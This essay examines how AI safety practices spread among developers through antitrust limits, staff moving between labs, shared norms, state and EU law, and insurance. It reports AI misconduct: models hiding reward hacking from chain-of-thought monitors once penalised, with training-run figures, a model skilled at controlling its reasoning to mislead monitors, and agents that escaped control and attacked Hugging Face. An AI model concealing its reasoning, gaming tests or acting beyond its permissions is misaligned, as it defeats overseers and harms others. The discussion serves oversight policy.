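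One of the government's allegations was that the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit devices to clean exhaust fumes before the 1967 model year. The state then approved devices from independent suppliers, and the carmakers found that they could fit such devices to 1966 models. They settled the case that autumn through a consent decree, without admitting guilt. They promised not to delay pollution controls together or exchange certain confidential technical information.

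Half a century later, in July 2021, the European Commission similarly ruled that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had broken competition law in meetings between 2009 and 2014. The companies were developing systems that inject a fluid called AdBlue into a diesel car's exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more fluid can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and they reached a common understanding of how much fluid it would use on average. Each then knew that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Volkswagen and BMW accepted fines totalling €875 million, and Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

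The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, including their common design for the opening through which drivers add AdBlue and their discussions of the fluid's quality. A standard opening helps every driver and leaves each company free to build a cleaner car, while an agreed limit on tank size holds back whichever company would have done most to cut emissions.

An AI slowdown differs from both cases because AI developers would be holding back a product that might be dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back equipment that made their product safer. The developers' standards body could still repeat the carmakers' offence, for example if its members agreed how many weeks of safety testing were enough and that none of them would advertise more, because the minimum would then become a maximum. A safer rule would set a minimum and leave every member free to exceed it and to advertise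 doing so.

### The dispute over an exemption

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three companies could work together on safety as airlines do, without the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted. Both positions are reasonable if they concern different acts. The companies can probably share warnings and write a fair standard under existing law, but a joint delay may require a waiver.

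Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Sharing information already carries the least legal risk, but the bill could still be useful because a cautious company lawyer may block an exchange that a court would have allowed. Nothing in Claims Journal's description suggests that the bill would cover a slowdown.

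The bill's supporters looked for a faster way to get it through Congress. By mid-September, lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. Even so, Bloomberg said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

Trump objected to the slowdown itself. On September 14, he belittled Anthropic and OpenAI's push for it and called existential fears about AI "a hoax". Two weeks later, he welcomed the companies' accord on internal controls and auditors. His administration seems willing to let competitors meet about safety standards but not about the pace of development. His appointees run the two agencies that enforce antitrust law.

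Most antitrust experts do not want an exemption either, judging by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, asked specialists from across the political spectrum how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The most common answer was that there should be no exemption, but that guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would be welcome. One respondent said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that the developers' incentives had already proved inadequate and that the government should regulate them directly.

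One expert cited the *Professional Engineers* decision to argue that the agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety at all. In the expert's view, the agencies have no expertise in AI risk, and if they accepted safety as an excuse, other industries would soon seek exceptions for their own worthy causes. The expert also preferred guidance to a statute because the agencies can withdraw guidance when the technology changes.

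The Justice Department could give guidance through a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan that a company has described to it. Guidance can be quick. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer questions about joint health projects within seven days. But a letter does not bind anyone outside the department. Customers injured by an agreement can still sue as a class and claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

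A letter may be enough for companies that want to share jailbreaks or run a common test. Companies that agreed to a joint delay would still risk triple damages, so a law such as the compulsory waiting period that Amodei has proposed would be much safer. Companies that obey such a law have not made an agreement with each other, and they are free to lobby for it together.

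## How people who change employers carry practices with them

Competition law limits what rival developers can promise each other, but an engineer can leave one company and join its rival within days, bringing years of experience of how the old employer tested and protected its models. Researchers have brought at least a few safety methods from one AI organisation to another, although there is little evidence for most claimed transfers.

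### What the law lets an employee take

Employees can take their skills to a new job but not their employer's trade secrets. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, gives the definition most American states use. A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors don't know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Model weights and the details of a training run would normally qualify. Employees mostly keep what Gilson calls tacit knowledge, the expertise people gain through experience and can't easily write down.

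For someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, tacit knowledge might include a sense of when a model is performing below its ability, the habit of rerunning a test with better tools before believing a low score, and knowing which virologist to call. Unpublished test questions, however, probably belong to the old employer.

An employee's skills are hard to separate from an employer's trade secrets, and Gilson argues that this makes lawsuits slow, expensive and unpredictable. A company that sues also risks revealing the secret in court. Companies still sue. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied.

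Employees can probably take safety methods to a new employer more easily than most other knowledge. A technique that makes training cheaper is worth much less to its owner once a rival has it, so the owner has a strong reason to sue. But a better test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons loses little of its value when a rival also uses it. A confidentiality agreement may still cover the test, but the old employer has less to gain by enforcing it.

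### Why California lets people leave

Many employers outside California use non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids these agreements. The law firm WSGR's *California Extends Prohibition on Noncompete Agreements* (2024) dates the statute to 1872. Under Section 16600.5, which took effect in 2024, a void agreement is unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it.

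OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and Nvidia are headquartered nearby. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where courts can enforce reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of its British staff had to wait up to a year before joining a competitor.

Gilson wanted to explain why Silicon Valley had outgrown Route 128, the technology district around Boston. The best-known explanation came from AnnaLee Saxenian, who had argued in 1994 that California's open business culture encouraged engineers to change jobs and spread what they knew. Gilson argued that the law had shaped that culture, because Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California didn't.

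He argues that firms face a free rider problem. All the firms in a district may gain if engineers move freely, because each firm learns from the others. But any one firm would do even better by locking in its own engineers while hiring everyone else's, so no firm has a reason to let its engineers leave. California's ban prevented firms from locking in their engineers. This effect was accidental, because legislators adopted the ban decades before the electronics industry existed.

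Silicon Valley's early firms sued employees who left, and accepted that staff would move between companies only after the lawsuits failed. By 1997, suing had become embarrassing. When the database company Informix sued eleven programmers the day after they left for its rival Oracle, Oracle bought advertisements advising Informix to hire programmers instead of lawyers.

Gilson also warned that free movement of employees reduces the reward for inventing something, because competitors soon learn it. A developer that spends years training a safety team may likewise lose half of it to a rival. The public doesn't necessarily lose, though, if those people do the same work for the rival.

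Later research partly supports Gilson. Breschi and Lenzi (2010) cite a 2006 study by Fallick and colleagues, who found that graduates in California's computer industry changed jobs significantly more often than those elsewhere. The study found no such difference outside the computer industry, although the ban covers every trade, so the ban seems to permit job-hopping rather than cause it. The Cato Institute cites a finding that men in California's computer industry are 56 percent more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. That comparison reveals little about the ban's effect, because the ban applies to both groups.

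### Tracing knowledge through patents

Frequent job changes spread knowledge only if people use what they learned at their old firm at the new one. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut tested this in 1999 with semiconductor patents. A patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so citations roughly show who learned from whom.

Almeida and Kogut started with important chip patents and looked at where the later patents that cited them came from. They compared these with similar patents from the same period that did not cite the originals, because local citations might otherwise reflect only the clustering of chip firms. Citations were unusually local in some regions, above all Silicon Valley, but not in others. They then used patent records to follow the inventors from firm to firm, and found that knowledge spread locally where inventors moved between local firms.

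This is good evidence that technical knowledge travels with people, though regions where engineers change employers often may also differ in other ways, such as how often engineers from rival firms meet socially. It is only indirect evidence about safety, because a habit of careful testing isn't patented, and companies that adopt such a habit rarely record where it came from.

### Where AI researchers go

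The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 60 percent of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three rivals, with 25 percent going to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

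In the third quarter of 2026, Google DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These ratios partly reflect growth, since a fast-growing company hires many more people than it loses even if its staff are no happier than staff elsewhere.

Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022. A team that grows at that rate goes from 100 people to 252 in a year, so at least 60 percent of them have been there less than a year. Practices at a company growing this fast depend heavily on the habits newcomers bring and on how quickly the company can teach them its own.

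According to older figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), reported by Fortune (2025), Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and for Google DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. SignalFire (2026) did not update these numbers. Neither data set separates safety staff from other engineers.

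Staff moves may also matter more as companies publish less, because a company that can't read about a weakness in a rival's papers may still hire someone who knows to look for it. Nolan notes that Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers in 2025, and that work exposing weaknesses in its products became harder to publish.

### Moves that bear on safety

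The best-known move began at the end of 2020, when Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. They took with them a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Tom Brown, had published it in 2017. Amodei and Brown also co-wrote the 2022 paper in which Anthropic used the method to train a helpful and harmless assistant. This overlap links the practice to the people, but the method was public, so Anthropic could have adopted it without them.

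Geoffrey Irving's career is a clearer example. At OpenAI in 2018, he co-wrote the proposal for AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable human judge can spot the flaws. He published more work on debate at DeepMind, and again after he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. DeepMind continued to work on debate after he left. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the company's safety team's work on overseeing stronger AI systems is still on debate.

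Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until May 2024, when he resigned, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic that month and announced that his new team would work on several of the same problems, including how weak supervisors can train stronger models. His announcement is direct evidence that a research agenda moved with him, but it does not show how much his move changed the way Anthropic trains or releases its models.

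Frontier safety frameworks have a less direct link to former OpenAI staff. Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI, founded the research group that METR grew out of, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. Anthropic credited their organisation with helping to develop its first framework. They seem to have developed the idea of such frameworks after leaving OpenAI, and no public evidence suggests that they brought it with them. Their contacts at several companies probably helped it spread. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

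For many other moves, nobody has published evidence that the person brought a particular practice to the new employer. Jade Leung went from OpenAI's governance team to the UK institute, where she became chief technology officer. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in early 2026 to lead OpenAI's preparedness work. Each of them may still have changed how the new employer handles risk.

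### The norm against training on written reasoning

Professional norms can also spread without anyone changing jobs. The clearest example among AI developers is the norm that they should not reward or penalise a model for the content of its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model plans to cheat on a task, it often writes the plan there, where a person or another AI system can read it.

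A model penalised for writing "I'll edit the test so that my code passes" may learn to stop mentioning that it cheats instead of learning to stop cheating. In March 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz responded to an OpenAI paper with *The Most Forbidden Technique*, his name for training on a model's reasoning. He wrote that the paper showed that models under enough pressure learn to hide their intentions.

Some people doubted that the reasoning was worth protecting. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported tests in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Shah and Farquhar recall mostly hearing that such reasoning was unfaithful and therefore useless.

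Their team at Google DeepMind disagreed. A model can often solve an easy problem without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may have little to do with its answer. On a hard problem, it needs the written steps to make progress, so they should be informative. Many of the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour, such as evading a company's monitoring, would take difficult reasoning.

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for preserving the ability to monitor models' written reasoning. The group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. They acknowledged that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions would affect monitorability. Shah and Farquhar now describe a "tentative industry consensus" on the importance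 of written reasoning and give their own team much of the credit. They are not neutral judges of their team's influence, but others have adopted similar positions. In March 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated readable reasoning as a safeguard.

Google published unusually concrete evidence for the norm in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or gaming the grading of a task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose 26 percent.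 The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If those signs track actual hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run, there were 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. Anca Dragan co-wrote Google's post and was also an author of the joint paper, so at Google there is a documented link between the professional norm and someone who speaks for the company on safety.

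Companies follow the norm unevenly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such accidents at Anthropic. It adds that preserving readable reasoning had not been a top priority there, because Anthropic's argument that its models are safe did not rely much on it. Outsiders can't watch a training run, so they depend on companies to admit these mistakes.

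A company can also follow the norm of leaving written reasoning alone and get little benefit if the model's important reasoning steps happen elsewhere. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* quoted a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual written sequence.

### The employees' letter

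Staff can also put pressure on several companies at once without leaving their jobs. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it was published on July 28, 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,386 later. It asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

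When an employee asks her company to slow down, her managers can answer that rivals would carry on and the company would fall behind. That answer is weaker when the rivals' employees sign a joint letter asking for the same thing. Signers are also better protected when there are many of them. In June 2024, only thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter demanding the right to warn the public about AI risks, and several withheld their names.

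But Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed the 2026 letter, according to Willison, so it was not simply pressure from below. The letter demanded nothing of the companies, which made it easy for executives to support. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that this reflected the regulatory climate, since the government had recently held up models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if all the signers had been researchers or engineers at the ten companies that Zeki Data tracks, they would have made up less than 7 percent of the researchers and engineers there.

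The letter's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other events. The day after it appeared, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, Axios reported. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Within days, Amodei called for a slowdown. By then, OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face, which could have changed executives' minds without the letter. The letter at least showed executives that many employees at their own companies and at rivals would support a slower pace.

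### Shared assumptions and dissent

People in a small community who share training, friends and former employers may also share assumptions. At least four people who co-wrote the joint paper on written reasoning had once worked at OpenAI: Irving, Barnes, Daniel Kokotajlo and David Luan. By 2025 they worked for a government institute, an evaluator, a forecasting group and Amazon, respectively. Agreement among those organisations is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among organisations without such ties.

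One team can also influence researchers elsewhere. Shah and Farquhar write that their group advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. The group also moved most of its research away from sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts, because the tool had mostly performed badly in practical tests. They believe this move significantly influenced outside researchers. Their reasons were good, but if much of a field follows one team's judgement, it will also follow that team's mistakes.

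The history of written reasoning shows both the narrowness and a way to overcome it. By Shah and Farquhar's account, much of the field shared a mistaken belief, and a group of insiders persuaded others to drop it. But the new consensus also had a gap. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which could help a model mislead its monitors. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because OpenAI had not yet introduced the benchmark that measures this ability.

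People who leave a company can spread disagreement as well as habits. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Within three years their new company, Anthropic, had published a safety framework, and OpenAI then published its own. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares. OpenAI dropped such agreements after the news site Vox exposed them. The forecasting group Kokotajlo founded now publishes estimates that critics use to judge the companies' promises.

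This reply only partly answers the worry about narrowness. When someone leaves in protest, the company that most needed their dissent loses it. If cautious people collect at one developer, its standards may rise while those at the least cautious developer fall. Most of these dissenters also disagreed with their employers about how seriously to take known dangers, not about which dangers exist. People from outside the field, such as virologists or accident investigators, are more likely to think of a hazard that nobody at the companies has considered.

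## How courts and legislators turn common practice into a duty

A safety practice that spreads as companies copy each other and hire each other's staff can become a legal duty for every company, including those that never chose it. A judge may decide that any careful company would have followed the practice, or a legislature may write it into a statute.

### Negligence and industry custom

Negligence law makes people and companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The injured person must generally prove that the defendant had a duty to be careful, failed to meet it, and so caused the harm. The standard of care is the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable firm in the same position.

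In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for how much care the law requires. A firm should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. Suppose a filter costs a developer $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The filter saves an expected $10 million a year, so leaving it out is negligent under the formula. For the worst AI risks, nobody knows the probability, so courts are likely to look at what other developers do.

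Hand had already considered how much weight courts should give common practice. In March 1928, the tugs Montrose and T.J. Hooper were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the last barge in each line. Four other tows had taken shelter after a radio forecast that morning. The masters of the Montrose and the Hooper missed the forecasts because their personal radios didn't work. The tugs' owner had neither supplied radios nor checked the masters' sets.

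In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court found two tugs unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with them. Judge Hand reasoned that a radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and the only way to learn of some dangers. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure; a whole calling may have unduly ...". The ruling concerned seaworthiness, but American lawyers cite it as the leading authority on custom in negligence cases.

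The case poses the greatest risk to a company that lags behind its peers. Hand reasoned that when some owners had thought a device necessary, they were right and the others were "too slack". The careful owners did not have to be a majority. Seven developers in METR's comparison promise to test for full capabilities. A person harmed by an ability that another developer's weak testing had missed could cite those promises as evidence that better testing was practical. The developer could still answer that better testing cost too much or would not have prevented the harm.

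Courts can also find fault when a whole industry omits a precaution, but they rarely do. Hand did not need to go that far, because some tugs had radios. The Washington Supreme Court went that far in Helling v. Carey (1974), when it held eye doctors liable for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a woman in her early thirties, although the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The disease affected about one in 25,000 people of that age. Critics of the decision doubted that judges were better placed than doctors to decide who needed the test.

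Courts could face a similar question about how developers monitor their own models. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and others testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or try to restrain the models through prompts. A court could find these measures inadequate for a model that can break into other companies' networks, no matter how many developers use them.

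Custom still gives companies a reason to adopt safeguards slowly as a group. If no company adopts an expensive safeguard, an injured person must convince the court that reasonable care required it without being able to cite a more careful competitor. Negligence law also works only after someone has suffered harm, and a settlement leaves other companies without a ruling to follow. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT may be an early test. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence among the claims.

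### California's Senate Bill 53

Legislators can act before anyone is hurt. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, much as negligence law does. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Its less strict replacement, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

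The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) builds on what companies were already doing. Its findings describe publishing a framework as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily, but add that not all of them report enough. The law therefore requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. A developer counts as large if it has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

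The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, outside assessment and risks from models used inside the company. Another is how the developer "approaches" incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer must explain its approach but doesn't have to adopt those standards or practices. A developer that said it reviews its rivals' practices once a year and adopts those it finds suitable would probably satisfy this part of the law.

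The law is stricter about developers' own promises. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. This goes further than ordinary negligence law, under which American courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care but not as the standard itself, partly because they don't want to punish companies for adopting strict rules.

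A developer can also change its promises, and even weaken them, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it, was closer to a standard of care. It required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

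Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's ten subjects and its finding about industry best practice almost word for word. California's legislature had itself copied what companies were already doing.

New York changed some of the wording. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, so a general statement of its approach would be easier to challenge than in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and can consider requiring further reports. Large developers pay for the office, and each must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state. Injured people cannot sue under the act.

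Federal policy may override both state laws. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Europe's "state of the art"

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to find another way to show regulators that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

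The Code treats best practice as what providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. A company can therefore match most of its peers and still fall short, as the tug owner did.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
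| Benchmark | How a developer "approaches" industry-consensus best practices | How it "handles" them, "in detail" | State of the art |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

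A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million in Europe but only $1 million for a single violation in California.

### Enforcement so far

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 or a fine under the EU's rules by early December 2026. The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, the company's framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own against people's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

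In a different matter, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

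Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

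The older laws have practical advantages for the state. KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports that the state wants the court to make OpenAI change how it does business. SB 53 mainly offers the attorney general fines. Its reporting duty is also narrow, because most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and a dangerous escape can cause none of these. However, an unfair competition claim can rest on breaches of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the state's case.

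### Why a company might promise less

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. "We will test every new model for 30 days" is easier to break, and easier to prove broken, than "We will conduct appropriate testing." In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the watchdog could bring its complaint only because OpenAI had written down a fairly specific condition, and OpenAI could resist it only because the condition was not more specific.

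The fines are probably too small to create much of this pressure by themselves. If finishing a promised test would delay a model by a month and cost $50 million in sales, a $1 million fine will not determine whether the company finishes it. A fine that small also gives the company little reason to remove the promise. Lawyers are more likely to worry about claims that the company deceived the public, or about a plaintiff reading the promise aloud to a jury.

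Public comparison of frameworks discourages vague wording, and the 30-day rule makes comparison easier because a company that replaces "will" with "may" in an important commitment has to publish the change and defend it. But this only works if people read the documents and care about the difference, and vague wording has survived in several frameworks that have been public for more than a year.

Legislators can also specify what a safety framework must contain. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, so a developer can't leave out the security of model weights or the internal use of its models, but the law doesn't set how much security is enough. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. The final law requires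 developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

Tying legal duties to common practice creates a different problem, because the regulated companies decide what is common. The largest developers run the Frontier Model Forum and would run the planned Standards Authority, both obvious places to look for an industry consensus. This gives them limited power under SB 53, since a developer only has to explain how it approaches the consensus. They would have much more power if a court treated that consensus as the standard of care.

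Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that federal agencies set binding standards, including minimum safety measures, which could draw on industry best practices. Companies would still supply most of the ideas, but an agency could reject weak ones. Europe's "state of the art" standard reduces companies' influence differently, because one developer's advance can raise what regulators expect of all of them. This may also tempt a developer to keep an expensive new safeguard secret, although one that can easily afford it might be glad if rivals had to match it.

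Courts can still find the industry's common practice inadequate. Both state laws leave other legal duties in place, so a developer that fully follows its framework can still be negligent. This liability is the best protection against developers weakening their frameworks together, but it requires a plaintiff who can show that the missing precaution caused the harm.

### Anthropic's two documents

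In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that sets out what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from what the law requires.

The arrangement is well justified because it lets a company try out an ambitious commitment in its voluntary policy without risking a fine if the commitment proves unworkable. If every sentence in the policy were legally binding, lawyers would probably remove the most useful ones.

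The state may find the best-known safety promises the hardest to enforce. Anthropic was an early supporter of SB 53, and a California State Assembly analysis lists it as backing the bill while several industry groups opposed it. But Anthropic's compliance document is separate from the policy that rivals copied, which suggests that the law's penalty for breaking a framework applies only to the compliance document.

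The attorney general could dispute that reading. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fits the Responsible Scaling Policy fairly well. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The case against OpenAI rests partly on public assurances, so calling a policy voluntary would not necessarily protect a company that misled people about following it.

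In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its language about pausing, keeping the documents separate also mattered less than one might expect. If that language had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would still have let Anthropic remove it, as long as the company published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

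## What insurers can and cannot demand

A company that may have to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to buy insurance, and its insurer then has a reason to care how it behaves. An insurer that covers several rivals can ask all of them for the same safeguard, so insurance is another way for a practice to spread. But a company has less reason to prevent accidents if its insurer will pay for them, a problem economists call moral hazard.

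Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that arranges insurance for AI, but it did not fund the research.

### Four levers and what they need

The simplest way for an insurer to influence a client's precautions is through the premium. If sprinklers would cut a factory's expected fire claims by $30,000 a year, the insurer can lower the premium by up to that amount, and the owner gains by installing any system that costs less per year than the discount. The insurer can also make precautions a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the client lets them lapse. It can inspect the client's equipment and give advice based on accidents at other clients. Or it can refuse cover, which hurts the client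 most when a law, a lender or a customer requires insurance.

Insurers need loss data to set prices. They can't work out a fair discount for sprinklers, for example, without knowing how many fires sprinklers stop. They can inspect clients and set conditions for coverage with less data. An engineer can see that a safety valve is stuck without knowing exactly how often stuck valves cause explosions. But the insurer has to know what to look for, and the client has to let the insurer's engineers in.

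Insurers can also influence only those developers that want insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's working group on frontier AI that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that never has to pay for harm has little to insure against. The losses must also be small enough for the insurer to pay, because an insurer gains nothing by preventing damage its policy would not have covered.

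Where these conditions hold, an insurer can have more reason to be careful than its client. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner gains nothing from protecting them, but an insurer that covers the whole street pays fewer claims. Trout expects insurers to add little where customers already punish carelessness. A developer whose model makes too many mistakes will lose customers whether or not it is insured, but it may not lose them if the model helps a stranger attack a hospital.

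### Boilers, reactors and ransomware

Steam boilers were well suited to insurance. A public meeting after a disastrous explosion in 1854 led to an association in Manchester that inspected boilers but did not insure them, according to the actuarial paper *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. In 1859, a new company became the first to offer insurance along with inspection.

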